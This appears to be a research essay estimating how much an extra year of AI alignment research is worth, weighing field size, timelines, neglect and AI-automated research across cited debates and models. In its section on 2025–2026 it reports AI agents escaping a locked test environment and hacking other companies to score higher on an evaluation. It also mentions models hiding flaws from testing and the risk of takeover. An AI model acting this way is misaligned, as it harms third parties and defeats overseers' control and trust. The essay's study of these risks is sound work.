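The inputs are also unlikely to be independent. Rapid AI progress would make AI companies richer and bring the deadline closer, while a crash might delay the deadline and cut off funding. Suppose growth is always 40% with a 3-year deadline, 21% with 8 years and 10% with 15 years. Before the relevance adjustment, the average field size then falls from about 41,000 researcher-years to 13,000, but the harmonic mean falls only from 9,700 to 9,400. Using the average therefore causes a much smaller error, and the value of an extra researcher-year stays almost the same.

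The effect of the Anthropic money similarly depends on how soon it turns into research. Adding 5,000 researcher-years (before the relevance adjustment) to every future would lower the value of one more researcher-year by 43%. But many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and new researchers take time to train. If the money added only 500 researcher-years in futures where the deadline is three years away, and 5,000 in all others, the value would fall by 15%.

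## Futures in which few people work on alignment

Here, a small field is one with a total of fewer than 5,000 relevance-adjusted researcher-years, a third of the figure in Hazem's calculator. The definition is numerical because the value of an extra year of research depends heavily on the chance that the field is small.

By the end of 2026, the technical researchers McAleese counts will have done about 3,800 researcher-years of work. The total can therefore end up below 5,000 only if little time is left or much of that work turns out to be irrelevant to the real problem.

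### Routes to a small total

Even if society doesn't ignore the problem, few people may work on alignment because advanced AI arrives soon. If the deadline is the end of 2027, the counted total will be about 4,700, and doubling the field's growth rate to 40% for the last year would add only about 140. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement on slowing AI development signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research.

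Progress may also be too sudden for a reaction to help. Suppose a dangerous system appears 18 months after the first one that alarms the public. A government that responds by paying for 10,000 new researchers, who each need two years of training, gets no extra work from them in time. But if this happens at the end of 2035, ordinary growth of 21% a year will already have brought the total to about 23,000. Sudden progress that far off leads to a small field only if most of the earlier work doesn't apply to the new systems.

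People may miss warning signs because a model behaves well whenever it is tested, or because engineers treat each failure as an ordinary bug and patch it. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks it quite unlikely that owners who heavily test and monitor very profitable AI systems would miss a radical change in those systems' values. His view depends on the change affecting something the owners measure. Owners also have less reason to look if a misaligned system keeps making money.

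Attention might also rise without leading to more relevant work. New money and staff might go to content filters, privacy or the effects of AI on jobs. These may be worth paying for, but they don't increase N. On the strictest reading of Silva's paper counts, only 9% of safety research is relevant to the problem. Applying that share to the counted total would leave about 340 researcher-years so far.

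Finally, the decisive work may happen inside one secretive company. If only 50 people can study the crucial system, and they have two years, they do 100 researcher-years of work on it. Everyone else's work helps only to the extent that it applies to that system. Hanson thinks one project can rarely keep a powerful technology secret for long. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which supports Hanson's view. But if AI systems are speeding up the research, a lead of a few months could be enough for one company to do the decisive work alone.

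These routes overlap, so we can't simply add their probabilities. A short deadline makes it more likely that progress will look sudden, and a company that has just automated its research has more reason to keep quiet about it.

### Hanson's case for waiting

Hanson (2017) argued in *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* that the main reason for society to worry about AI risk early is the possibility of "foom". In this scenario, one small team finds an improvement to its AI system, the system finds more improvements, and within hours to months it is more powerful than the rest of the world put together. Nobody outside the team could then hold it in check. Without foom, Hanson expects law, competition, social norms and politics to restrain AI systems as they already restrain firms and governments, which are also more powerful than any individual. The only other reason he accepts is a desire to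 keep all future generations under the present generation's control, which he doubts is worth pursuing.

Hanson makes similar arguments in later pieces. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in 2019, he said that people will know more about the problem later and that resources spent now have other uses. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* he gives the example of a taxi firm whose scheduling AI stops picking up passengers. The firm would notice quickly and replace it. He thinks it would be harder to deal with an AI that runs an army and stops answering to its government.

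Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written on AI risk without pay, drafted a reply in August 2017 and posted it later as *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*. Dai gave four reasons for urgency that don't need foom:

- Human property rights may not survive once AI systems are far more capable than people, even if many such systems develop together.
- Alignment is an extra constraint that probably makes a system costlier to design and run. If the first human-level systems are unaligned, aligned ones may never catch up.
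- AI systems may take over the economy at a rate that is slow for them and fast for people.
- Superintelligent systems could probably manipulate people's beliefs and values, and a person without an equally capable aligned system would have no defence.

In the comments, Dai added that the safest approaches seem to require answers to hard philosophical questions, and that finding those answers might take a century. Waiting for a clear ten-year warning before starting would then be hopeless. Hanson doubted that the philosophy would help much and expected to do more useful work once people could see what the systems looked like.

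Hanson and Dai disagree more deeply about whether late effort can replace early effort. Hanson told Dai that solving problems depends mostly on total resources, so it makes sense to save resources for a later push. Dai answered that this advice can't apply to researchers, because someone who stays out of alignment today doesn't cause more researchers to appear later. A funder can save money, but it will join a large pool of funding at a time when qualified people are scarce. This forecast has held up fairly well, since people in the field now expect a large increase in funding and experienced supervisors are in short supply.

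Other commenters also doubted that a late push would work. One guessed that a software team's output is proportional to time multiplied by the logarithm of the number of programmers. On that formula, 100 programmers working for one year achieve as much as 10 working for two, but use five times the labour. If alignment is similar, a surge of people in the last year would raise effective effort much less than it raises headcount. The commenter allowed that independent teams looking for a single breakthrough might not have this problem.

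Someone else made a simple version of the averaging argument. They argued that if foom has a 50% chance of happening, and there would be ten times as much funding without it, people today should plan for foom. If returns are logarithmic and total effort is ten times as large without foom, foom accounts for 91% of the expected value of an extra year of work. Hanson could accept this arithmetic and still reject the 50% chance of foom.

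Hanson also told Dai that human-level AI wasn't remotely close. He called it "crazy extreme" to give human labour a 15% chance of becoming obsolete within ten years, as Christiano had, and said he would happily bet against it. That part of his case for waiting has not held up well. But he also advised waiting for signs of a problem and then moving resources to it. Those signs have arrived, so his view now implies a large effort, and people can check whether one follows.

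### Who does the work if takeoff is slow

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued in *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work* (2022) that the speed of takeoff (the passage from today's AI to AI far beyond human ability) affects how many people work on alignment. In a fast takeoff, he expected, the danger never looks much more obvious than it did when he wrote, so people already worried about catastrophe do most of the alignment research. In a slow takeoff, weaker systems show many of the same problems first, and industry puts a lot of work into fixing them because it wants products that behave well.

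Shlegeris's examples are methods that alignment researchers once regarded as their own proposals, such as getting models to debate each other or using current models to help evaluate the next one. He came to think that companies would use simple versions of these anyway. The early researchers' contribution was to work out the limits of such methods in advance. Newcomers should therefore work on the parts of the problem that they predict industry will leave alone.

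On this view, some alignment problems can get little work even when N is large. Suppose alignment gets 50,000 researcher-years, of which 48,000 go to failures that customers notice and 2,000 go to all other failures. If those other failures are the ones that end in catastrophe, the relevant total is 2,000, and a newcomer who can identify them is working in a small-field future.

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, replied to Shlegeris that people don't respond to problems that are concealed. A slow takeoff gives people more years to notice failures, but that doesn't help with failures nobody can see. The extra time may even make matters worse if developers use it to train away the visible symptoms. Wentworth's point seems right, and it means that slow takeoff doesn't guarantee a large field. But it doesn't show how many of the dangerous problems are concealed. Human-level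 systems might exist for several years before far more capable ones, and some of the earlier systems' failures would be hard to miss.

### Critch and Christiano on later investment

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, once told a story in which trillion-dollar technology companies try to make their systems do what they want and fail. Christiano, discussing it with him, took Critch to be saying that extra alignment researchers hardly matter because the companies will be trying so hard already. Christiano disagreed for four reasons:

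- Few people work on these problems now, so a few more make a large proportional difference.
- If a huge investment is coming, early work and training can be very valuable, because fields are hard to expand quickly.
- AI progress may be so fast that nobody can solve the problems just in time without earlier groundwork.
- Many customers will be reasonably happy with a misaligned system that pleases the board and passes its audits, so commercial incentives may stop short of safety.

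The first reason is the weakest, because a large proportional difference today matters only if the field stays small or early researchers speed up its later growth. The second reason is one way this could happen. The last two are reasons to expect little relevant work even from rich and highly motivated companies, and the fourth is close to Wentworth's argument.

Critch said his actual position was narrower. He didn't want existing alignment researchers to leave. He thought a new person of Christiano's ability would do more good working on interactions among many AI systems and many groups of people, which the companies have less reason to study. He would change his mind if the companies stopped trying to make their systems do what the companies want, but he didn't expect that. His advice therefore depends on his forecast that N will be large for alignment, and someone who thinks there is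 a 25% chance of a small N has less reason to follow it than someone who puts the chance at 2%.

### The comparison with pandemics

Covid-19 is a test of whether a disaster makes society prepare for worse ones. The neglect of catastrophic pandemics continued after it, though Shulman noted that one might have expected Covid-19 to end that neglect. The Biden administration asked Congress for a pandemic prevention programme much like the one that people worried about such risks had proposed. Congress turned it down as a low priority, and engineered pandemics stayed off the political agenda.

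Governments spent enormous sums on vaccines for the virus that was already killing people, then balked at spending on the next one. They might likewise react strongly to AI systems that are doing damage but weakly to research on systems that don't exist yet. Commercial incentives favour a larger field in AI, though, because companies make money from models that follow instructions, whereas hardly anyone profits from preventing a pandemic.

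### What society did in 2025 and 2026

Public concern about AI is now high. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI and 74% said they didn't trust the leaders of AI companies. This concern affects N only if it changes what people do.

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two other companies to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident forced the company to pause its own training. Fortune (2026) reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated similar incidents,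 and that both were also said to be working on more powerful models. These responses count against the idea that people will explain every warning away. They are weaker evidence about concealed problems, since other companies could detect what the agents did.

The *Pacing the Frontier* statement came out a week later. Its signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development. They didn't ask for more alignment research. If none of the 1,386 signatories already worked on technical alignment and all of them had moved into it, the counted field would have nearly tripled.

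State legislatures have gone further than Congress. California, New York and Illinois have passed the three strongest state laws, which make large developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), California's has been in force since January 2026, and the other two take effect at the start of 2027. The lead lawmakers behind them evidently don't think the laws are enough. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they called on the companies to agree on a framework for slowing down together.

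In September, Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor. By December, Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator that could block dangerous models, but none has become law.

Regulation changes the size of the field mainly by giving it more time to grow or by making companies hire. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House task force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. Some of those auditors may do relevant research. Others may be alignment researchers who leave research to do audits, in which case the rule shrinks the field.

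Anthropic's delay in pretraining its next model is the clearest case of a company giving up speed. Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had put off pretraining by at least six weeks, to January, mainly to improve security and alignment. In September, Amodei (2026) had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that capabilities must advance more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. One commenter on a forum post about the announcement, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), asked whether the delay was just a normal gap between training runs. Another pointed out that Anthropic was making other sacrifices, including moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety.

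Rough arithmetic suggests that moving researchers could add more to N than the delay does. A delay adds to N only as far as it postpones the deadline, and other companies keep working in the meantime. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that this one postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. With about 730 people in the counted technical field:

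| Change | Researcher-years added before the deadline |
|---|---|
| Deadline moves back two to three days | 4–6 |
| Deadline moves back six weeks | 84 |
| 100 capabilities researchers switch to alignment for a year | up to 100 |
| Deadline moves from the end of 2027 to the end of 2032 | 8,100 |

The last row assumes 21% growth, which is close to what Lifland thinks is necessary. He argues that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. Governments and companies have so far done nothing close to this.

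What the companies choose to work on also matters. Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks very small. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets this as a belief that good operations and moderate caution are enough. Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate for future ones. If Mowshowitz is right, a company could double its safety staff and still add little to the work that future systems require.

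The record of these two years does not clearly support either side. People noticed the warnings, and there has been rapid growth in safety papers, fellowships and pledged money, roughly as Hanson and Shlegeris would predict. But the most visible reactions have been polls, statements, bills and short pauses, and these have not yet led to a large increase in relevant research.

### How likely a small field is

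The probability that the total stays below 5,000 depends on when the deadline comes and how much of the counted work is relevant. The first column of the table below gives the relevant effort per counted researcher-year, which can exceed 1 because academics and uncounted company staff also contribute. The third column assumes 21% growth. The last two give the probability that the deadline comes before the total reaches 5,000, one for someone who expects advanced AI soon and the other for someone who expects it later. All the probabilities are judgments, and the totals leave out research by AI systems.

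| Relevant effort per counted year | Probability | Total reaches 5,000 in | Deadline first, short timelines | Deadline first, long timelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 20% | 2034 | 80% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 2031 | 65% | 30% |
| 1 | 30% | 2028 | 30% | 5% |
| 2 | 30% | Already reached | 0% | 0% |
| Chance of a small field | | | 38% | 16% |

A reasonable range is therefore about 15% to 40%. The 1,000-year field in the three-scenario example is much less likely than this because, even if the deadline were today, it would require that only about a quarter of the work done so far counts.

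Faster growth alone doesn't change the range much. At 40% a year from 2027, the 2034 date moves to 2032 and the 2031 date to 2030, while the 2028 date still falls in 2028. This lowers either figure by only a few points. A federal law would probably matter more for any power it gave to hold back a dangerous model than for the research it funded.

Evidence about relevance would move the estimate more. If the two lower settings had a 30% chance each and the two higher ones 20% each, the range would rise to about 22–50%. If the lower settings had a 10% chance each and the higher ones 40% each, it would fall to about 9–27%. AI companies could resolve part of the uncertainty about relevance by publishing how many of their staff work on alignment and what those people do. The rest depends on whether today's methods keep working on more capable systems. If someone found a dangerous goal in a model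 that had passed every existing test, the estimate of relevant past work should fall immediately, and the chance of a small field would rise unless enough time remained for new people to respond.

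## Whether a researcher counts for more when the field stays small

Futures in which the field stays small probably differ from other futures in more than the field's size. If size were the only difference, a 15–40% chance of a small field would matter a great deal. But if few people work on alignment because governments and companies don't care about it, those institutions may also ignore the findings. If the field is small because AI arrives early, researchers may not have time to finish their work.

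### A weight for each future

The formula E[f'(N)] treats the size of the field as unrelated to everything else. Giving each future a weight, w, removes that assumption:

E[w f'(N)] = p₁w₁f'(N₁) + p₂w₂f'(N₂) + …

The weight w is the product of three factors. The first is the stakes, or how much better the world is if alignment succeeds than if it fails. The second is tractability, or how much an extra year of work raises the chance of finding a solution, relative to what the usual returns curve gives for a field of that size. The third is the chance that developers use the findings. Until now, f(N) has covered both finding a solution and getting developers to use it, but w now accounts for use separately. Only relative weights matter, so w can be set to 1 in any one future and the other futures weighted relative to it.

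In the three-scenario example, suppose the stakes in the small field are 80% of what they are elsewhere, and tractability and use are each half. These moderate discounts multiply to make w one fifth. The small field then accounts for 24% of the expected value of an extra year instead of 61%.

| Weight w in the small field (1 elsewhere) | Small field's share of the value | Expected value of an extra year, compared with w = 1 |
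|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76% | 161% |
| 1 | 61% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 44% | 69% |
| 0.2 | 24% | 51% |
| 0.1 | 14% | 45% |
| 0 | 0% | 39% |

The top row is included because w can exceed 1. For example, if small-field futures are more dangerous, a researcher has more risk to remove.

Averaging w and f'(N) separately and then multiplying gives the wrong answer, because

E[w f'(N)] = E[w] × E[f'(N)] + Cov(w, f'(N)),

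and the last term, the covariance, is negative when the weight is low in the futures where marginal value is high. With w at one fifth in the small field, the average weight is still 0.92. Multiplying that by the average marginal value overstates the value of an extra year by a factor of 1.8.

Under logarithmic returns, the leverage of a future is proportional to w/N. A year of work in a field a tenth the size therefore does more good unless w also shrinks to a tenth or less. Most disagreement about small-field futures is over whether w shrinks that much.

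### The case for focusing on small fields

In 2014, Cotton-Barratt and Ord compared slow takeoffs, which last years or decades, with fast ones, which last months, weeks or days. In a slow takeoff, they expected concern about AI to spread through society until safety work had at least as much support as work on climate change. People could then do perhaps hundreds of times as much safety work as they had done before. Researchers would also know by then what kind of system they were dealing with, which could make their work several times more valuable.

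A fast takeoff would leave no time for any of this, so early work would be a much larger share of the total. Cotton-Barratt and Ord concluded that safety researchers should generally focus on fast takeoffs, even though a slow one would be better for the world. If the total is 200 times larger in a slow takeoff and returns are logarithmic, an extra year does more good in a fast takeoff unless w is less than 1/200 of its value in a slow one.

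They also warned against assuming a fast takeoff when making strategic decisions. Technical researchers can reasonably assume one because their work has little effect on takeoff speed. Strategic decisions may change that speed, in which case the assumption would leave out one of their main effects.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord give the example of neuromorphic AI, which imitates the structure of the brain. Such a system would be hard to understand and control, so anyone who takes a fast takeoff for granted should oppose building one. But a system that is hard to understand may also be worse at improving itself, which would make a fast takeoff less likely. They thought this might be a reason to prefer the neuromorphic approach.

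The effect they describe can be large. On the curve where each doubling adds five percentage points, the chance of success is 10% with 1,000 researcher-years and about 27% with 10,000. Moving one percentage point of probability from the smaller field to the larger one raises the overall chance of success by 0.17 points, as much as about 140 extra researcher-years would. A strategist who assumes the field will stay small counts this benefit as zero.

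### Cotton-Barratt's 2015 estimate

A year later Cotton-Barratt put numbers on the comparison. He called the safety problem S (for "soon") if roughly human-level AI arrived within 20 years, and L (for "later") if it arrived in the 50 years after that. His first model assumes that returns are logarithmic and that extra work today doesn't change how much other people do. The value of a little more work on S, relative to L, is then the product of three ratios:

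v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

Here p is the probability of facing the problem, n is how relevant today's work will be to it, and r is the total of relevant resources that people will put into it before they need a solution. The last ratio is upside down because marginal value is proportional to 1/r. Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, where he worked:

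| Ratio | Number of estimates | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, soon to later | 8 | 0.22 | 0.17–1.7 |
| Relevance of today's work, soon to later | 5 | 1.5 | 0.5–3 |
| Total resources, later to soon | 5 | 10 | 1.4–30 |

The medians multiply to 3.3, so work aimed at early AI came out about three times as valuable, even though early AI was considered much less likely. The relevance ratio is above 1 because people can better predict what will help with systems only a few years away.

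This evidence is weak. All the estimates came from one institute, and the researchers had discussed the probabilities before giving them, so those eight figures weren't independent. Multiplying the lowest estimate of each ratio gives 0.12, and multiplying the highest gives about 150. Cotton-Barratt noted that using a different person's estimates could reverse the conclusion. He also left out a term for how many orders of magnitude each problem's difficulty might span. If one spanned six and the other three, that term would change the answer by a factor of two.

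He thought the result raised a serious possibility that early AI deserved more attention. He thought it gave stronger support to the view that neither problem was several orders of magnitude more valuable to work on than the other. A second model, in which early work attracts later workers, tends to favour working on the later problem.

The 2015 model covers only one of the three factors in w, tractability, and only through the relevance of today's work. It leaves out the stakes and the chance that developers use the findings. The conclusion would reverse if those two together were less than 30% as large with early AI as with later AI.

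The estimate of the resource ratio still holds up. The totals projected earlier at 21% growth were 4,700 researcher-years for a deadline 3 years away and 49,500 for one 15 years away, which differ by a factor of 10.5. The probability ratio is out of date, because few people who follow AI would now say that human-level AI is less than a quarter as likely to arrive by 2035 as in the following 50 years. If it is equally likely to arrive in either period and the other median estimates stay the same, work on early AI is 15 times as valuable as work on later AI.

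Cotton-Barratt also considered which way people would err without a model. People like concrete problems, which favours preparing for early AI, but they hate looking silly. If early AI has a 1% chance, preparing for it will look like a waste in hindsight 99% of the time, and it is hard to ask anyone to spend twenty years on that. He thought the fear of looking silly was probably stronger, so too few people would prepare for early AI.

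### Whether developers would use the findings

Wei Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can see that it exists and matters. They are unlikely to deploy a system until someone solves its legible problems, but they may well deploy one whose problems are obscure or fall in a common blind spot. Even a correct solution to an obscure problem is unlikely to end up in a deployed system, because nobody in charge knows that it is needed.

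Dai adds that problems leaders can't understand are often hard for researchers and funders to understand too, so few people work on them. This is a reason to expect a low w where N is small, because the same obscurity that keeps researchers away also stops companies from using what the remaining researchers find.

According to Dai, making such a problem understandable is almost as good as solving it. The weighted formula supports this for a small field. Suppose a field of 1,000 researcher-years has a 10% chance of finding a solution, and developers have a 20% chance of using it. One more researcher-year raises the chance that a solution is found and used by 0.0014 percentage points. Raising the chance of use from 20% to 21% adds 0.1 percentage points, about as much as 70 more researcher-years.

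Dai also argues that work on legible problems may do harm, because solving them brings deployment forward and leaves less time for the obscure ones. For that kind of work, w could be negative.

Several commenters doubted that leaders would stop even for an obvious problem. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, started calling itself MechaHitler. If they are right, understanding a problem is not enough to make leaders stop, and w could be low for legible problems too. A commenter also suggested that some problems may be legible because they matter more, in which case Dai's advice would send scarce researchers to less important problems.

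Commenters on Dai's follow-up list, *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, disagreed more sharply. One person thought AI companies wouldn't accept a solution to the deepest problems if someone gave them one, because the market rewards systems that serve the company. In this person's view, a leader who wanted to slow down would face pressure from investors, lose the job, or fall behind competitors. Someone else replied that the heads of the leading companies would certainly accept a free solution to loss of control over AI, since they would be among the victims if control were lost.

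Both can be right, because the answer depends on how much performance or time a company loses by using a method. Companies would probably adopt a method that prevents a takeover and lowers a model's performance by 1%. They might refuse one that lowers it by 30% or takes a year. A small field has less time to reduce these losses, so companies may adopt few of its methods even if they all want to survive.

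Neglect can also be a sign of wider incompetence. *Worlds where we solve AI alignment on purpose…* (2026) compares current efforts with the Apollo programme, where engineers ran many simulations and planned for remote possibilities. Its author says that AI capabilities receive more than 100 times as much investment as safety, that companies drop commitments once these become hard to keep, and that pessimists rarely reach positions of power in those companies. The author argues that such a civilisation would succeed only by luck.

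The author admits to making many strong claims with little justification, but does give a reason to expect w and N to fall together in neglectful futures. That argument is much weaker if the field stays small only because AI arrives early, since a careful society can also run out of time.

### Lost futures and closely balanced ones

Some futures may end in failure whatever anyone does, and an extra researcher is useless in them however small the field is. An extra researcher is also useless where success is already certain, which suggests that effort matters most where the outcome could go either way.

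Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, models this idea formally in *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026). The model assumes that a unit of effort raises the log-odds of success (the logarithm of the odds) by a fixed amount, α, whatever the starting odds. If the chance of success is p, a unit of effort raises it by αp(1 − p). This gain is largest when p is 50% and falls towards zero as p approaches 0% or 100%.

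Usually nobody knows p, so the gain has to be averaged over its possible values:

- The average of p(1 − p) is E[p] − E[p²].
- E[p²] equals the variance of p plus the square of its mean.
- The expected gain is therefore α times (p̄(1 − p̄) − Var(p)), where p̄ is the mean of p.

Uncertainty about p thus always lowers the expected gain if the mean stays the same. Forethought gives the example of a city council vote with even odds. If the members are undecided, lobbying may work. If they will follow the mayor, who has already decided but hasn't told anyone outside, the odds are still even but lobbying achieves little. Similarly, p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is known to be 50%, but averages only 0.09 when p is equally likely to be 10% or 90%.

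The discount is usually modest. Forethought applied the model to the chance that humanity, if it survives, reaches a mostly great future. The author's distribution put most of its weight close to zero, and this cut the expected gain by only about 60%.

The S-shaped returns curves from earlier, Nᵏ/(Nᵏ + Mᵏ), show how closeness trades off against the size of the field. On those curves the log-odds are k ln(N/M), so one more researcher-year raises them by k/N, and

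f'(N) = (k/N) × p(1 − p).

An extra year is worth more in a smaller field because of the 1/N factor, and less when the chance of success is closer to 0 or 1 because of the p(1 − p) factor. If one field has even odds of success and another a tenth its size has a 10% chance, an extra year is worth 3.6 times as much in the smaller field. If the smaller field's chance is 2.6%, the year is worth the same in both. At 0.1%, it is worth only 4% as much in the smaller field.

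So small-field futures are unimportant only if success in them is close to hopeless, not just unlikely. With this curve, w should leave out hopelessness, since p(1 − p) already includes it.

Experts disagree about how close to hopeless such futures are. Yudkowsky's view is closer to the 0.1% case. *Success without dignity*, a reply to him, argues that there is a real chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the field hardly grows and makes no surprising discoveries. On that view, a small field can still be in the range where the outcome could go either way and extra effort is most valuable.

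Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) also expects safety research to matter most in intermediate scenarios, where a substantial effort can succeed, rather than in optimistic ones, where existing methods largely suffice, or pessimistic ones, where the problem is essentially unsolvable. In the pessimistic scenarios, technical research is unlikely to reduce the risk much, but it could produce evidence that no method works and so persuade governments and companies not to build the systems. A researcher could therefore still help by showing that nobody has solved alignment, even in a future where attempts to solve it would fail. This depends on people taking the evidence seriously, which they may not do in a society that neglects the problem.

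When success depends on several things going right, Forethought recommends working on one as though the others will. If developers would use good findings in only one in five small-field futures, all the value of technical research in a small field comes from those futures. A researcher should therefore choose work that suits developers who are short of time but willing to listen. Cotton-Barratt and Ord's warning also applies here, so someone who could make developers more willing to listen shouldn't take that willingness for granted.

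### How little time changes the comparison

The formula gives the value of one year of work, but a career may last many years. If the field is small because the deadline is near, each researcher has fewer years to contribute.

With totals of 4,700 researcher-years for a deadline 3 years away and 49,500 for one 15 years away, logarithmic returns mean that each year of work does about ten times as much good if the deadline is early. But a trained researcher can do only three years of work before the early deadline, compared with 15 before the late one, so this person's work does about 2.1 times as much good in total if the deadline is early. Someone who first needs two years of training can do one useful year before the early deadline and 13 before the late one, and does about 20% less good in total if the deadline is early.

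These figures leave out the time developers need to adopt a method. If adoption takes a year, the trained researcher loses a third of the useful time before an early deadline and a fifteenth before a late one, although everyone else's last year of work is wasted too.

### What success is worth if AI arrives early

The stakes also depend on timing, because avoiding an AI takeover doesn't guarantee a good future. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor, compares futures in which AI systems fully automate AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. The value of reducing takeover risk is the size of the reduction multiplied by the value of the future without a takeover. A footnote to the Effective Altruism Forum version, *Are short AI timelines really higher-leverage?*, sets the value of a future after a takeover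 at 0 and the value of the best achievable future at 1.

MacAskill and Taylor each estimated the chance of getting past four obstacles to a near-best future, given no takeover and success with the obstacles before. Taylor's figure comes first in each cell:

| Obstacle avoided | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people control nearly everything | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
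| Another catastrophe, such as war or a pandemic | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Too few people in power have good enough values | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| People fix their values too early or fail to bargain well | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
| Product | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.16 / 0.042 |

The note gives slightly different products for 2045, 0.14 and 0.043. On either set of figures, the future is worth most if automation comes in 2035. It is then worth 29% more than if automation comes in 2027 on Taylor's numbers and 54% more on MacAskill's, which the note rounds to 30–50%. Early automation probably means a faster takeoff, which makes it easier for a few people to seize power. Late automation makes it more likely that China leads, and Taylor and MacAskill both think extreme concentration of power is more likely if it does.

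Someone should focus on 2027 rather than 2035 only if doing so would reduce the risk by about 30–50% more. MacAskill and Taylor find it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately meet this condition. Far fewer people will have worked on the problem by 2027 than by 2035, and the risk is probably higher in 2027, so there is more of it to remove. For these people, MacAskill and Taylor favour the short end of a 2-to-10-year range.

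By contrast, the note advises funders to focus on timelines closer to 2035. Tens of billions of dollars are hard to spend effectively before 2027, because new organisations have no time to grow and new researchers have no time to train. For work on making the future better if there is no takeover, such as preventing coups, the note tentatively favours timelines of more than ten years.

MacAskill and Taylor don't put much trust in their numbers. They had expected later automation to be better, until they considered how much more likely it made Chinese leadership. They say they could easily have ranked 2027 first if they had used a slightly different model or done the exercise on another day. Their two estimates of how often good enough values end up in power also differ more than threefold, although this difference largely cancels out when each author compares one date with another.

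The discount for lower stakes is small. If the stakes in the small-field scenario are 65–78% of those elsewhere, as the two estimates imply, and nothing else differs, that scenario's share of the value falls from 61% to between 51% and 55%. A weight as low as one fifth would require large further discounts for tractability and use.

If advanced AI arrives early, safety research might even be more likely to be used. MacAskill and Taylor point out that safety researchers now have close ties to the leading companies, and many work there, so the companies are more likely to adopt what they find. Those ties could help much less if governments take over the projects or China takes the lead.

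### Two kinds of small field

A small field that results from early AI should therefore have a higher weight than one that results from neglect. The guesses below set each factor to 1 in the 10,000-year future, and assume that each kind of small field totals 1,000 researcher-years:

| Why the field is small | Stakes | Tractability | Use | w | Value of a year, compared with the 10,000-year future |
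|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI arrives early | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 5.0 times |
| Society neglects the problem | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 1.2 times |

The stakes figure for early AI comes from MacAskill and Taylor's range, and the other figures are judgments. The stakes are below 1 under neglect because a society that handles alignment badly will probably handle other dangers badly too.

If the two kinds of small-field future are equally likely, their average weight is 0.31 and they supply about a third of the expected value. Early AI is still a strong reason to expect an extra year of a trained researcher's work to count for more. Neglect is a weak reason, because if the chance that the work is used falls from 0.3 to 0.2, a year is worth less in a neglected field than in one ten times the size.

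## What changes if AI systems do most of the later research

The totals so far count only work by people, but AI systems already do some alignment research and may soon do most of it. They could enlarge the total far more than recruitment can. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) used AI agents as alignment researchers. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, or $35,000 for a year without breaks. At that rate, the $1.5 billion budget for 5,000 human researcher-years in the earlier example would pay for about 43,000 agent-years, excluding the cost of computers for the experiments.

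If AI systems do 99% of the work and returns are logarithmic, an extra year of human work could be worth a hundredth of what the human total alone would suggest. How far its value falls depends on whether the AI work arrives in time and whether it replaces human work or builds on it.

### The case for leaving questions until later

The 2026 Forum post *Which questions can't we punt* applies this reasoning to AI strategy, the study of how the arrival of advanced AI might go and what people should do about it. There are more open questions than people to study them, but at some point AI help and wider human attention will greatly increase the capacity for this research. Work done today that could be redone then may be worth orders of magnitude less as a result, unless people need the results sooner or the work makes the AI help arrive earlier or perform better.

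The post defines the early period as ending a month or two after research capacity reaches 100 times today's level. Its guess is that this is about five years away, but it could be anywhere from 1.5 to 15. People should concentrate on decisions that fall within that period. They should take a brief first look at the rest, in case help from AI systems never comes, and then put most of them off.

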